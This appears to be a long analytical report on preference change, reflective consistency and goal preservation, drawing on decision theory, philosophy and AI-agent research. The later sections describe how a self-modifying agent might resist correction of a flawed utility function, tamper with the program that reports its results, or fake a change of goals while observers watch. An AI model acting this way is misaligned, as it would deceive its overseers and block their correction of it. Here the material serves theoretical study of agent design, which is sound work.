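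Strohmaier and Messerli draw a similar conclusion. They think that the weighing relation is itself a more fundamental preference, so the model does not describe a change in fundamental preference. They also doubt that the model covers every case. For example, a student's weighing relation might rank every combination that includes mathematics below every one that does not. She is choosing between medicine, which has a great professor, and physics, which involves a lot of mathematics. She might forget about the professor or the mathematics, but nothing she could have in mind would make her prefer physics. If she later became passionate about mathematics, her weighing relation itself would have changed.

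Such models need not fit everything. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, assume that an observer knows the attributes of the alternatives and can watch someone's choices over several periods. An employer, for example, might at first choose workers by their education, experience and gender, and then decide that gender should not matter. Boissonnet and colleagues propose two tests of whether she has changed for a reason and consistently:

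1. If the same attributes matter to her in two periods, she must rank the candidates the same way in both. Once gender has stopped mattering, she must also be indifferent between any two candidates who differ only in gender.
2. Having dropped gender, she may not bring it back unless her attitude to some other attribute has changed in the meantime.

They prove that someone passes both tests exactly when a fixed ranking of attributes, together with a fixed preference about which attributes to count, could have produced their choices. In each period, the employer can question only the attributes she is aware of. An employer who stops considering gender in March and starts again in April, with no other change, fails the second test. A claim that an algorithm is fixed can therefore be false even if the algorithm responds to more than information. Passing both tests would show only that the employer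 chooses as if she had such a preference, not that she has one.

### Causes that carry no information

The strongest evidence against explaining every changed choice by information comes from causes that act directly on the brain. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that heroin interferes with the nervous system, on which preferences depend, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect similar effects from brain damage, lack of sleep, and healthy changes such as growing up and pregnancy. They think anyone who insists that preferences are stable should explain why these causes do not work as they seem to, but Stigler and Becker did not try to do so.

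Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who quits because her friends nag her and she wants a peaceful life. At first she still craves cigarettes and would smoke if nobody minded. After some months she finds smoking disgusting. Her decision to quit follows from what she already wanted, but she learns nothing new about smoking before she comes to find it disgusting. Perhaps her body or her habits have changed. Stigler and Becker might say that she has lost her skill at enjoying cigarettes, but disgust seems to be more than a lack of skill.

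Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides a clearer case. The disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, studied 3,090 patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada. The assessors did not know which drugs each patient was taking. Of all the patients, 5.0 per cent had problem gambling, and 13.6 per cent had at least one of four disorders (gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating). At least one of these disorders was present in 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others.

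Swallowing a tablet gives a patient no evidence about the odds at a casino. If the tablet makes them gamble, something other than information has changed their choices. The survey does not fully establish that the tablet has this effect, because it covered patients at a single time and the drugs were not randomly assigned. Patients who were more likely to gamble anyway might also have been more likely to get agonists. Most patients on agonists had none of the disorders, so the drug's effect would have to depend on something else about the person. Even so, the difference is large, and dopamine is closely involved in how strongly rewards attract people, so a direct effect of the drug is the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

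It is less clear what the drug changes. It might make patients care more about winning, which would be a change in taste. It might make them overestimate their chances, which would be a change in belief without evidence. It could also draw them to the slot machine without altering what they value or expect, since people can want something more without liking it more. And Stigler and Becker could say that the patients always wanted excitement and that the drug makes the same amount of gambling produce more of it. All four explanations fit a patient who used to stay at home and now goes to the casino.

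### Why choices alone may not settle it

Watching the patient make more bets might not help. Suppose someone can choose between two vouchers for the same umbrella, one valid tomorrow only if it rains and the other only if it stays dry. At first, they think the two outcomes are equally likely, value the umbrella at 15 in any weather and are indifferent between the vouchers. A week later, they treat the rain voucher as worth twice as much as the other. Two different changes would have this effect.

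| | P(dry) | P(rain) | Umbrella if dry | Umbrella if rain | Value of dry voucher | Value of rain voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Belief has changed | 1/3 | 2/3 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Taste has changed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

More complicated vouchers can't distinguish the last two rows either. If getting nothing is worth 0, a voucher that gives a chance r of the umbrella on a dry day and a chance s on a rainy day is worth 5r + 10s in both rows. The person would therefore make the same choice among any set of such vouchers whichever row was true.

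The reason is that expected utility depends only on the product of a state's probability and the utility of the outcome in that state. Take any probabilities P and utilities U, and any other probabilities Q that are above 0 in every state where P is. One can then define new utilities V that exactly make up for the difference:

V(outcome in state) = U(outcome in state) × P(state) / Q(state)

Q and V give every act the same expected utility as P and U do. The sign-reversal example showed that an observer cannot tell a competent person from a perfectly incompetent one from their choices alone. Here, even an observer who knows that the person is competent may be unable to tell what they believe.

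Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, so only the change of belief can explain the choices. The assumption is false for umbrellas, which are worth more when it rains, but we can't tell that from these choices. An economist who relied on the assumption would report a change of belief even if the person's beliefs had stayed the same and they had just come to hate getting wet.

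Jeffrey's theory offers a different solution. Bradley notes that a person's preferences determine their probabilities uniquely if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for them. But these include preferences between pieces of news, such as the news that it will rain. People can't choose the weather as they can choose vouchers, so to find out which news they would rather hear, an observer has to ask them or look at something other than their choices.

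### Telling a change of belief from a change of taste

The simplest further evidence is what people say about the odds. If the person with the vouchers now gives rain a probability of two thirds, a change in belief is the natural explanation. An experimenter could encourage honest answers by paying for accurate forecasts, although this also assumes that money is worth about the same to the person in both kinds of weather. Someone who would need a taxi in the rain might value money more when it rains.

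Other decisions can also help show whether a person's beliefs or tastes have changed. A person who has come to expect rain will probably bring in the washing and cancel a picnic, while one who has come to care more about keeping dry may do neither. Under the formula above, a change in taste could still explain all these choices if the value of everything had fallen by a third in dry weather and risen by a third in wet. But such a change would be very strange, and a weather forecast would explain them better.

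Experimenters can also control what people learn. They could show a forecast of rain to half of a group, chosen at random, and later tell them that it was for another city. If the forecast changed only their beliefs, their preference for the rain voucher should disappear after the correction. If the preference remained even though they again thought rain as likely as not, the experience would have changed something else. This would not by itself show that their taste had changed, since they might have become used to choosing that voucher.

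Researchers could test the patients with Parkinson's disease using games with known odds, such as bets on die rolls. If a patient states the odds correctly but still stakes more than before the treatment, a mistake about the odds doesn't explain the higher stakes. If the patient also says that winning matters more to them now, and the change disappears when the doctor withdraws the drug, a change in taste would be a good explanation. A patient who hates losing the money and feels unable to stop would be better evidence that the drug affects the decision rule.

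A researcher who met patients only later might still find that both their tastes and their beliefs had changed. People who come to love gambling may start to overrate their chances because they enjoy believing that they will win. In that case, the change in taste would have caused the change in belief. Asking patients every week from the start of treatment about the odds and their interest in gambling could show which changed first.

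## What reflective consistency means

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes for a different one. A patient who hates losing money at the slot machine but feels unable to stop probably has such a wish. Yudkowsky counts regret as enough, even if the agent can't act on it. A computer program might rewrite its own code, while a person may only be able to regret how they decide.

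### Three versions of the definition

Yudkowsky's main example is Newcomb's problem:

1. A predictor who has never been wrong studies an agent and predicts its choice.
2. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the agent to take only box B, and otherwise leaves box B empty.
3. The agent then takes either box B alone or both boxes.

Causal decision theory, one of the two standard decision rules, tells an agent to pick the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is there, so a causal agent takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

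Suppose the same agent considers the problem a day earlier. If it rewrites itself to take only box B, this will cause the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in that box. By its current rule, the agent should therefore adopt a different rule, even though it wants money as much as before.

Researchers who study artificial agents also use a weaker definition, under which a decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building similar systems. The difference matters for an agent that ranks another algorithm above its own but might still approve of keeping its own. This report uses the weaker sense, so an agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of keeping its algorithm even though it could replace it.

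Vladimir Nesov gave a third version in a 2010 LessWrong thread. He said reflective consistency is the same concept as copying one's preference correctly, as long as the preference also plays its proper part in decisions. He added this condition because something can be copied correctly without being a preference. For example, cells copy human genes very faithfully, but the genes do not reflect what people prefer.

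If "preference" means only what an agent values, the causal agent is consistent under Nesov's version. The rewritten agent wants money exactly as the old one did, so the preference was copied correctly. The old agent is still inconsistent under Yudkowsky's definition, because he includes the decision rule in what the agent assesses.

### Reflective stability

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 5 can build a successor to take over its work. Another satisficer would achieve an expected utility of 6, and a maximiser, which always picks the best option it can find, would achieve 9. Both are above 5, so the satisficer accepts either successor.

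This agent is reflectively consistent because it would approve of a successor like itself. But its decision rule is not reflectively stable, because it would also approve of a successor with a different rule. Stability always concerns a particular feature, so an agent's goal can be stable even if its decision rule is not. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily approve only of successors that want the same, because others would make fewer paperclips. The satisficer's goals may also be stable, if both of its possible successors value the same outcomes.

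The satisficer is a counterexample to the third part of the thesis, that a reflectively consistent agent keeps its program when its surroundings change. A satisficer approves of its program but may still replace it as soon as someone offers it a maximiser's program. A defender of the thesis can either require the agent to be stable as well as consistent, or claim only that it keeps its utility function. The second option seems better, since the thesis is mainly about what people fundamentally want.

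### Dynamic consistency

A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plan it judged best earlier, unless it has learned something the plan did not allow for. People often fail to do this when a reward is close. Suppose a woman can have £50 on day 10 or £100 on day 13, and values each by a common formula for impatience, known as hyperbolic discounting:

present value = amount / (1 + days to wait)

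| | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | Wait for the £100 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | Indifferent |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | Take the £50 |

The reversal comes from the shape of the formula, not from impatience itself. If she took 10 per cent off for each day of waiting instead, the £100 would always be worth about 1.46 times as much to her as the £50, and she would wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often discount as she does. Its example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more trivial indulgence each time a chance to save approaches.

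A single formula can produce both choices, as with the employees who planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate, so a fixed formula doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency. On day 0 the woman would choose to replace her formula with one that makes her wait, so she is also reflectively inconsistent.

Attitudes to risk, like impatience, can cause such reversals. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is equivalent to a 34 per cent chance of playing the first. Yudkowsky imagines charging such a person a penny to choose the riskier prize before a die decides whether the game goes on. If it does, the person pays another penny to switch back to the certain prize. By then they know how the die fell, but they could have planned for that result from the beginning.

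Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its future algorithm would decide differently. But a reflectively inconsistent agent need not be dynamically inconsistent. Defenders of causal decision theory can say that their agent never reverses a preference in Newcomb's problem, since it always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing, and that it would commit itself in advance only to influence the predictor. The agent is still reflectively inconsistent, because it would rather have a different algorithm.

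### Reflective equilibrium

People seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting their particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. In Yvain's *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a man called Bob says that ten years is a fair sentence for a homeless man who stole $1,000. After he has forgotten this, he suggests five years for a hedge fund manager who stole $1,000,000. He gives the same answers when asked again. But if he sees the two answers side by side, he will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them.

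This process can change people's judgements a great deal, and the result may depend on how they go about it. Bob might keep the ten years and raise the manager's sentence to thirty, or keep the five years and cut the homeless man's to a few months. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter standard, that Bob's judgements should also agree with those of a copy of him who saw the cases in a different order. Reflective consistency depends on whether Bob, with the algorithm he has now, would approve of keeping it, and does not require him to go through this process.

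Yvain supposes that an equation could predict the sentences Bob gives thieves from the thief's wealth, the sum stolen, how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his local team won. Bob would probably be horrified by the equation and would have brain surgery to remove it if he could. If a person's fundamental preference is their whole algorithm, including every bias and every effect of hunger, hardly anyone is reflectively consistent.

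Yvain thinks a tendency that has reached reflective equilibrium is about as close to a preference as people get. But if reflection changes Bob's standard of fairness as well as his sentences, he may end up with an algorithm that he approves of but didn't start with.

### Constancy without approval

Suppose a man has lost his temper in every argument for forty years and would take a pill to cure it. His way of deciding never changes, but he is not reflectively consistent, because he would change it if he could. His brother has the same temper but is proud of it and would refuse the pill, so in this respect he is reflectively consistent. Watching them argue would not reveal this difference, because they behave the same way.

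An agent can also approve of its own algorithm regardless of the results. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent that holds clear thought sacred and would refuse to rewrite itself for Newcomb's problem however much money was in box B. It does not regret losing the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky calls this agent only trivially consistent, because it places enormous value on the algorithm itself, apart from anything the algorithm achieves. An agent that valued its algorithm this way could approve of almost any algorithm.

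### Many preferences pass

Agents with opposite goals can each be reflectively consistent. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want them killed. An agent that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that gave it Gandhi's values. The entry adds that agents with incompatible starting probabilities or decision rules can also each approve of their own.

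Such differences persist as agents become better informed. An agent with a false belief about gravity will probably discover the error as it learns more physics, but the agent that wants paperclips has no such error to find, and learning physics only helps it make more of them. Nesov expected agents in general to become reflectively consistent, but even if he was right, their preferences could still be very different.

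One commenter on the Arbital entry suggested that designers need not choose the right preferences in advance, because they could build a system that adopts whatever people would endorse on reflection. Another replied that the system might learn a rule that fits people's ordinary judgements but fails in unusual cases. Designers would also still have to choose whom the system defers to, since an agent could approve of deferring to almost anyone. A convert, for example, might resolve to value whatever the leader of a sect values.

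A preference can be reflectively consistent and still seem defective. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines a man called Garfield who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on other days, although it feels the same. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. He is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. His preferences don't change as the days pass. If someone offered to cure him, he could refuse because he would then accept more pain on Mondays.

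Conversely, Lenman (2017) points out in *Reasons without Humans* that a correct utility function might be self-effacing, meaning that the best way to achieve what it ranks highest is to adopt a different one. For example, someone who wanted only to increase total human happiness might increase it more by coming to love a few people for their own sake.

### Whether rationality requires it

Yudkowsky does not think reflective inconsistency is always irrational. In one of his examples, a superintelligence offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It can read the parent's thoughts, and it will kill their daughter unless they choose by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. Picking box A to save the daughter would not meet this condition. A parent who could rewrite their own mind would add an exception for this one choice, but that would be an odd reason to call their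 earlier way of deciding irrational.

He therefore treats reflective inconsistency as a fault only when everyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff, regardless of how they made the choice. He thinks Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose. Gibbard and Harper, whom he quotes, argue instead that the predictor rewards irrationality.

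In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden objects more generally to requirements that link a person's attitudes at different times. He argues that what someone ought to think at one time does not depend directly on what they think at other times, and that their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should count in the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

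One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can tell what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that dispute, and concludes that personal identity cannot matter to what is rational. His other argument is that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective. That perspective consists of one's present state of mind, so it excludes forgotten beliefs just as it excludes other people's beliefs.

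*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012) applies this view to choices, using a version of Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman example. At 20 the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows that he will be a fervent rightist by 60, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed.

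| | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| At 20 | Left-wing gift only, no gifts, both gifts, right-wing gift only |
| At 60 | Right-wing gift only, no gifts, both gifts, left-wing gift only |

At each age, he prefers to make the gift he believes in at the time, whatever he does at the other age. So he makes both gifts, and they cancel out. At both ages, he would rather have kept the money than made both gifts.

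Hedden denies that this has to be irrational. In his view, rationality applies only to decisions a person can make now, because people can be responsible only for what they can do and believe they control. If the young man believes he can bind his older self, it is a mistake to sign the contract and leave the rest open. If he believes he cannot, signing is reasonable, and so is the second gift forty years later. The two selves are like two people who each do the best they can but get a result neither wanted.

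Critics of this view think some requirements extend over time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that there can be requirements on mental processes, such as reasoning, that Hedden's arguments don't rule out. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Hedden replies to Podgorski that requirements on reasoning might exist but would derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments.

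*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) tries to explain why inconsistency over time looks foolish. Its example is someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody argues that people want to tell plausible and flattering stories about themselves. Someone who swaps back spoils a story they could have kept intact, so they act against something they want at that moment. This could explain why breaking one's own plan seems irrational even if no requirement connects the two times.

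If Hedden is right, rationality does not require dynamic consistency, because dynamic consistency compares what a person decides at one time with what they planned at another. DiGiovanni draws this conclusion in *Against dynamic consistency* and says that an earlier self's intention does not oblige a later self to follow it. But he allows that the earlier self may rationally bind the later one if it can.

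The objection is weaker against reflective consistency. When an agent considers whether to keep its algorithm, it judges a possible successor by what it believes and wants now. It does not have to assume that the successor will be the same person or will owe it anything. People make similar judgements when they choose an executor for their will.

But on Hedden's view, reflective consistency is not a requirement either. He accepts that people may rationally want to be rid of an attitude that is not irrational. A woman who judges her talents accurately may wish she overrated them, because people who do tend to be happier and more successful. Her wish is not evidence that she should judge them differently, just as the threat to the daughter was not evidence against considering consequences.

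The nobleman's case also suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's claim that dynamically inconsistent agents are always reflectively inconsistent. At 20 the nobleman has no objection to his current algorithm, only to the one he expects to replace it as he ages. The woman waiting for £100 has reason to object to her current algorithm, because it already contains the formula that will make her take the £50.

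At 60 the nobleman may approve just as firmly of the algorithm he has by then. He could therefore be reflectively consistent at both ages even if his fundamental preference has changed. On Hedden's view, he would have no duty at 60 to act on what he wanted at 20.

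## Why an agent would keep its preferences, and when it would not

At 20 the Russian nobleman would presumably refuse a pill that turned him into a rightist overnight, because he would then give money to causes he now opposes. The usual version of this argument is the one about Gandhi and the pill that would make him want to kill people. It has four premises:

1. Gandhi foresees how the pill would change what he does.
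2. He judges those acts by the preferences he has now.
3. By that standard, they are worse than what he would do without the pill.
4. Merely having the new preferences brings him no benefit that makes up for this.

Suppose Gandhi assigns a utility of −100 to a killing, thinks the pill is 90 per cent likely to make him kill someone, and would receive a benefit worth 1 for taking it. Taking the pill then has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−100) + 1 = −89, and refusing it has an expected utility of 0, so he refuses. He would take a pill for the same benefit only if its chance of making him kill were below 1 per cent. He keeps his preferences because people are more likely to stay alive if he does, and the calculation includes no value for keeping those preferences for their own sake.

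### The argument in formal terms

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove theorems about an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action and its utility function for the next step. They compare three ways such an agent might value the future. The table applies them to Gandhi, assuming that after taking the pill he would give a killing a utility of +100.

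| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects later acts to follow | Gandhi's score for the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its new policy | 0.9 × 100 + 1 = +91, if he foresees the killing |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 0 + 1 = +1 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have | 0.9 × (−100) + 1 = −89 |

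A hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that gives everything the top score of 1. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, the highest value any future can have. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility to 1. After the reset, it has no reason to play well.

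An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep acting as before, so a change to itself makes no difference to the value it calculates. It may damage itself by accident, or take Gandhi's pill for any benefit, however small.

The realistic agent satisfies the first two premises by definition. If it starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every later version will also act optimally by that function. The proof relies on the agent giving nonzero probability to every possible observation. A successor that would respond worse to even one of them therefore has a lower expected value, so the agent will not choose it. A realistic chess player does not exploit the bug, because a successor content with every result would win fewer games. It might still tamper with the program that reports the results, since that would change its input but not its utility function.

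Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original utility function. Their theorems are more useful for showing how badly an agent can do if it lacks foresight or judges outcomes by the wrong standard.

Keeping the original function also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning this. Designers might avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal of satisfying people's wishes and having it treat what it learns as evidence about those wishes.

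### Foreseeing what a successor will do

Gandhi can predict the effect of the pill because the effect is simple. An agent considering building a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's specific actions, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 principle that trust in such a successor has to rest on general facts about how it reasons.

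If the agent demands proof, it has difficulty trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does:

1. The agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system, that the act is safe.
2. It considers a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.
3. It can prove that the successor will do only what the successor has proved safe.
4. To conclude that those acts will be safe, it also needs to know that whatever the system proves safe really is safe.
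5. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's acts safe in advance.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on his point to sketch proofs for two versions of updateless decision theory, which picks the act an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They say an agent trusts a later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

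UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has the same outward effect as a policy that specifies the resulting actions from the start. So if only outward behavior affects the results, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it does not already know.

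UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is 80 per cent likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green $2, so it may press red both times. An agent with this problem has a reason to switch to UDT 1.1.

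To prove that a UDT 1.0 agent would not want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems do not arise. They also assume that the agent does not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it does not know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They offer only conjectures about more realistic agents, which have limited time to think.

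These difficulties give Gandhi no reason to take the pill. He is unsure what he will do tomorrow even if he refuses it, but he only has to judge whether the pill makes killing more likely. The difficulties matter more to an agent that would benefit from becoming cleverer, because it loses that benefit if it refuses every change it cannot fully predict.

### Judging by a later standard

A person who fundamentally wants only to be satisfied has a good reason to take the pill if they would be perfectly happy afterwards. Taking it does not change that fundamental preference, since they judge every pill by how satisfied it would leave them. Gandhi wants people to stay alive, whatever he may come to feel about it, so being happy afterwards is not a reason for him to take the pill.

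The philosopher Duncan Macintosh argues in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) that rational people aim to satisfy the preferences they have when they choose. In his terms, a preference is satisfied when what the person preferred comes about, but the person gets utility from this only if they still prefer it then. A mother who buys life insurance wants her children to have money after her death, when she will have no preferences. If it were rational to pursue only what people will still want when it arrives, her reason for buying the policy would make no sense.

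A more recent objection, made by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has. Before the change, the agent has not yet neglected the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. They distinguish this rationality about means from the rationality of choosing one's ends for good reasons.

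The objection seems right about goals that lapse. A student who loses interest in medicine has not chosen a bad means to becoming a doctor. It is less convincing about the pill, because Gandhi has to decide whether to swallow it while he still wants people to live. Swallowing it then has an expected utility of −89, and he has an alternative worth 0.

### Changes that leave conduct the same

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself if the new version would do just as well by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues think this is an advantage, since a rewrite might let the agent reach the same decisions faster. Hibbard (2011) had proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent judging by its present utility function would not modify it, but he assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show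 that its changes will still be harmless by the original utility function. They note that this covers only situations the agent can reach, and that the new version might act badly in others.

A change can be harmless in this sense and still be drastic. Everitt and colleagues point out that every policy is the best one by some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum score whenever the agent's latest action follows the policy. A different pill could make Gandhi indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, but also make him want to do exactly what he would have done anyway. Nobody would die because of it. If the pill has a benefit of 1, taking it scores 1 and refusing it scores 0, so by the original argument he should take it.

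If that seems wrong, it is probably because we assume Gandhi also cares about his reasons for acting. He would then have a preference about his own preferences, and would count losing his concern for others as a loss in itself. Without that preference, the argument gives him a reason to protect his conduct, but he would trade his concern for human life for a small reward.

### When others respond to what one wants

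Sometimes people gain from having a preference even if they never act on it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a woman will receive $1,000,000 tonight if she intends, by then, to drink a poison tomorrow that will make her ill for a while. She does not have to drink it to keep the money. But she knows that tomorrow she will already have the money and no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to.

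Macintosh thinks she should change what she wants. If rationally intending to drink requires preferring to drink, and the intention is worth $1,000,000, she has good reason to acquire that preference. If she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness, then by her present standards, acquiring the preference and drinking the poison is worth $999,000, while keeping her current preferences gets her nothing. If she can't change her preferences just by seeing this, she might use a pill or hypnotherapy, or spend time with different people.

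Macintosh's simplest example is a man who owns no marbles and wants as many as possible. A neighbour who is tired of guarding a large collection offers him five if he comes to want exactly five, because he would then pass up chances to steal more. If the man keeps his present preference he gets none, so by that preference he should give it up. In a harsher version, the neighbour will give him five only if he comes to hate marbles. Macintosh thinks accepting is still rational, even though the man will later wish he had none, because the man can only choose by his present preferences.

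Macintosh and Gandhi agree on the first two premises, since both judge a change by its foreseen results and by their present preferences. They decide differently because somebody rewards the marble collector for wanting something else. Gandhi would also take the pill if the reward were large enough. For example, if a mind-reading tyrant would kill ten people unless Gandhi took it, refusing would score −1,000 and taking it about −90.

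The collector must overwrite a fundamental preference, with his own approval, because the new preference has to survive the loss of the reason for acquiring it. If he wanted five marbles only as a means of getting marbles, that preference would be derived, and it would disappear once its supporting belief did. He would then take the rest of the collection if the neighbour died and left it unguarded, whereas the neighbour wants him to become a man who would leave it alone.

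Macintosh considers whether someone who changes this much is still the same person. He imagines Christ deterring an attack by acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. Macintosh thinks Christ would survive the change because he reasoned his way to it from his original values. If someone had instead given Christ the same values by tampering with his brain, Macintosh thinks this could have created a new person.

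Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, ask why an agent in this position would not keep its utility function and just act differently. They answer that other people, like the tyrant, sometimes respond to the utility function itself, so a change in behaviour alone would not be enough. This reason applies only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants. An agent that could reliably fake the change would usually prefer to do so, and one much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its utility function or to fake a change.

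Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 work made goal preservation a standard topic in the study of artificial agents, allowed for this exception. He suggested that an agent might come to want revenge, even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, and reveal this desire to deter attacks. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. The other exceptions he listed in 2008 were agents that want their utility function to have a particular form and agents for which storing it takes too many resources.

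Everitt and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable for a chess program but often false for people, who can read one another's faces and care whether a friend or an employee is sincere. The marble collector is therefore a serious counterexample to the third part of the thesis, even if that part claims only that a reflectively consistent agent keeps its utility function when its surroundings change. He would have approved of keeping his utility function before the offer, but not after it.

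### Keeping the goal and replacing the rule

The woman with the poison could instead go on hating nausea but change how she decides. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it rational to adopt a disposition that benefits the agent and then to act on it, even if the act itself does not. A woman disposed to carry out profitable intentions could intend to drink, and then drink, without coming to prefer drinking. Macintosh notes that many people find it implausible that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition worth having. He thinks his own solution avoids this difficulty because once she prefers to drink, drinking is the best choice by the ordinary rule.

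In Newcomb's problem, an agent can calculate what a new decision rule is worth. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and will examine the agent tomorrow. Today, a causal decision theorist can either change itself into an agent that takes only box B or remain one that takes both boxes.

| | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
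| Stay a two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

By its own rule, the agent should therefore make the change. Unlike the marble collector, it keeps its utility function and replaces only its decision rule. Becoming a one-boxer is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

The causal agent has no reason to become a one-boxer in every case. If a predictor examined it last week, a rewrite comes too late to affect what is in box B. The agent would therefore prefer a rule that takes one box if the predictor examines it after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before. Decision theorists call this rule "son of CDT" (CDT stands for causal decision theory). Arbital describes it and updateless decision theory as reflectively consistent in different ways. Two agents that want only money could therefore each approve of their own rule and still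 disagree about how many boxes to take when the prediction was made last week.

An agent has a reason to keep its goal whenever nobody rewards it for changing that goal, but it has a reason to keep its decision rule only if the rule serves the goal.

### Measurements in language models

In an early study of related tendencies in language models, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. They looked for intransitive cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and asked each model whether it wanted to remove them. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike it, always chose to remove them, under six wordings of the question. Lucassen and colleagues suggested that more capable models might be more likely to abandon preferences that were unstable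 on reflection, but they called their results very preliminary.

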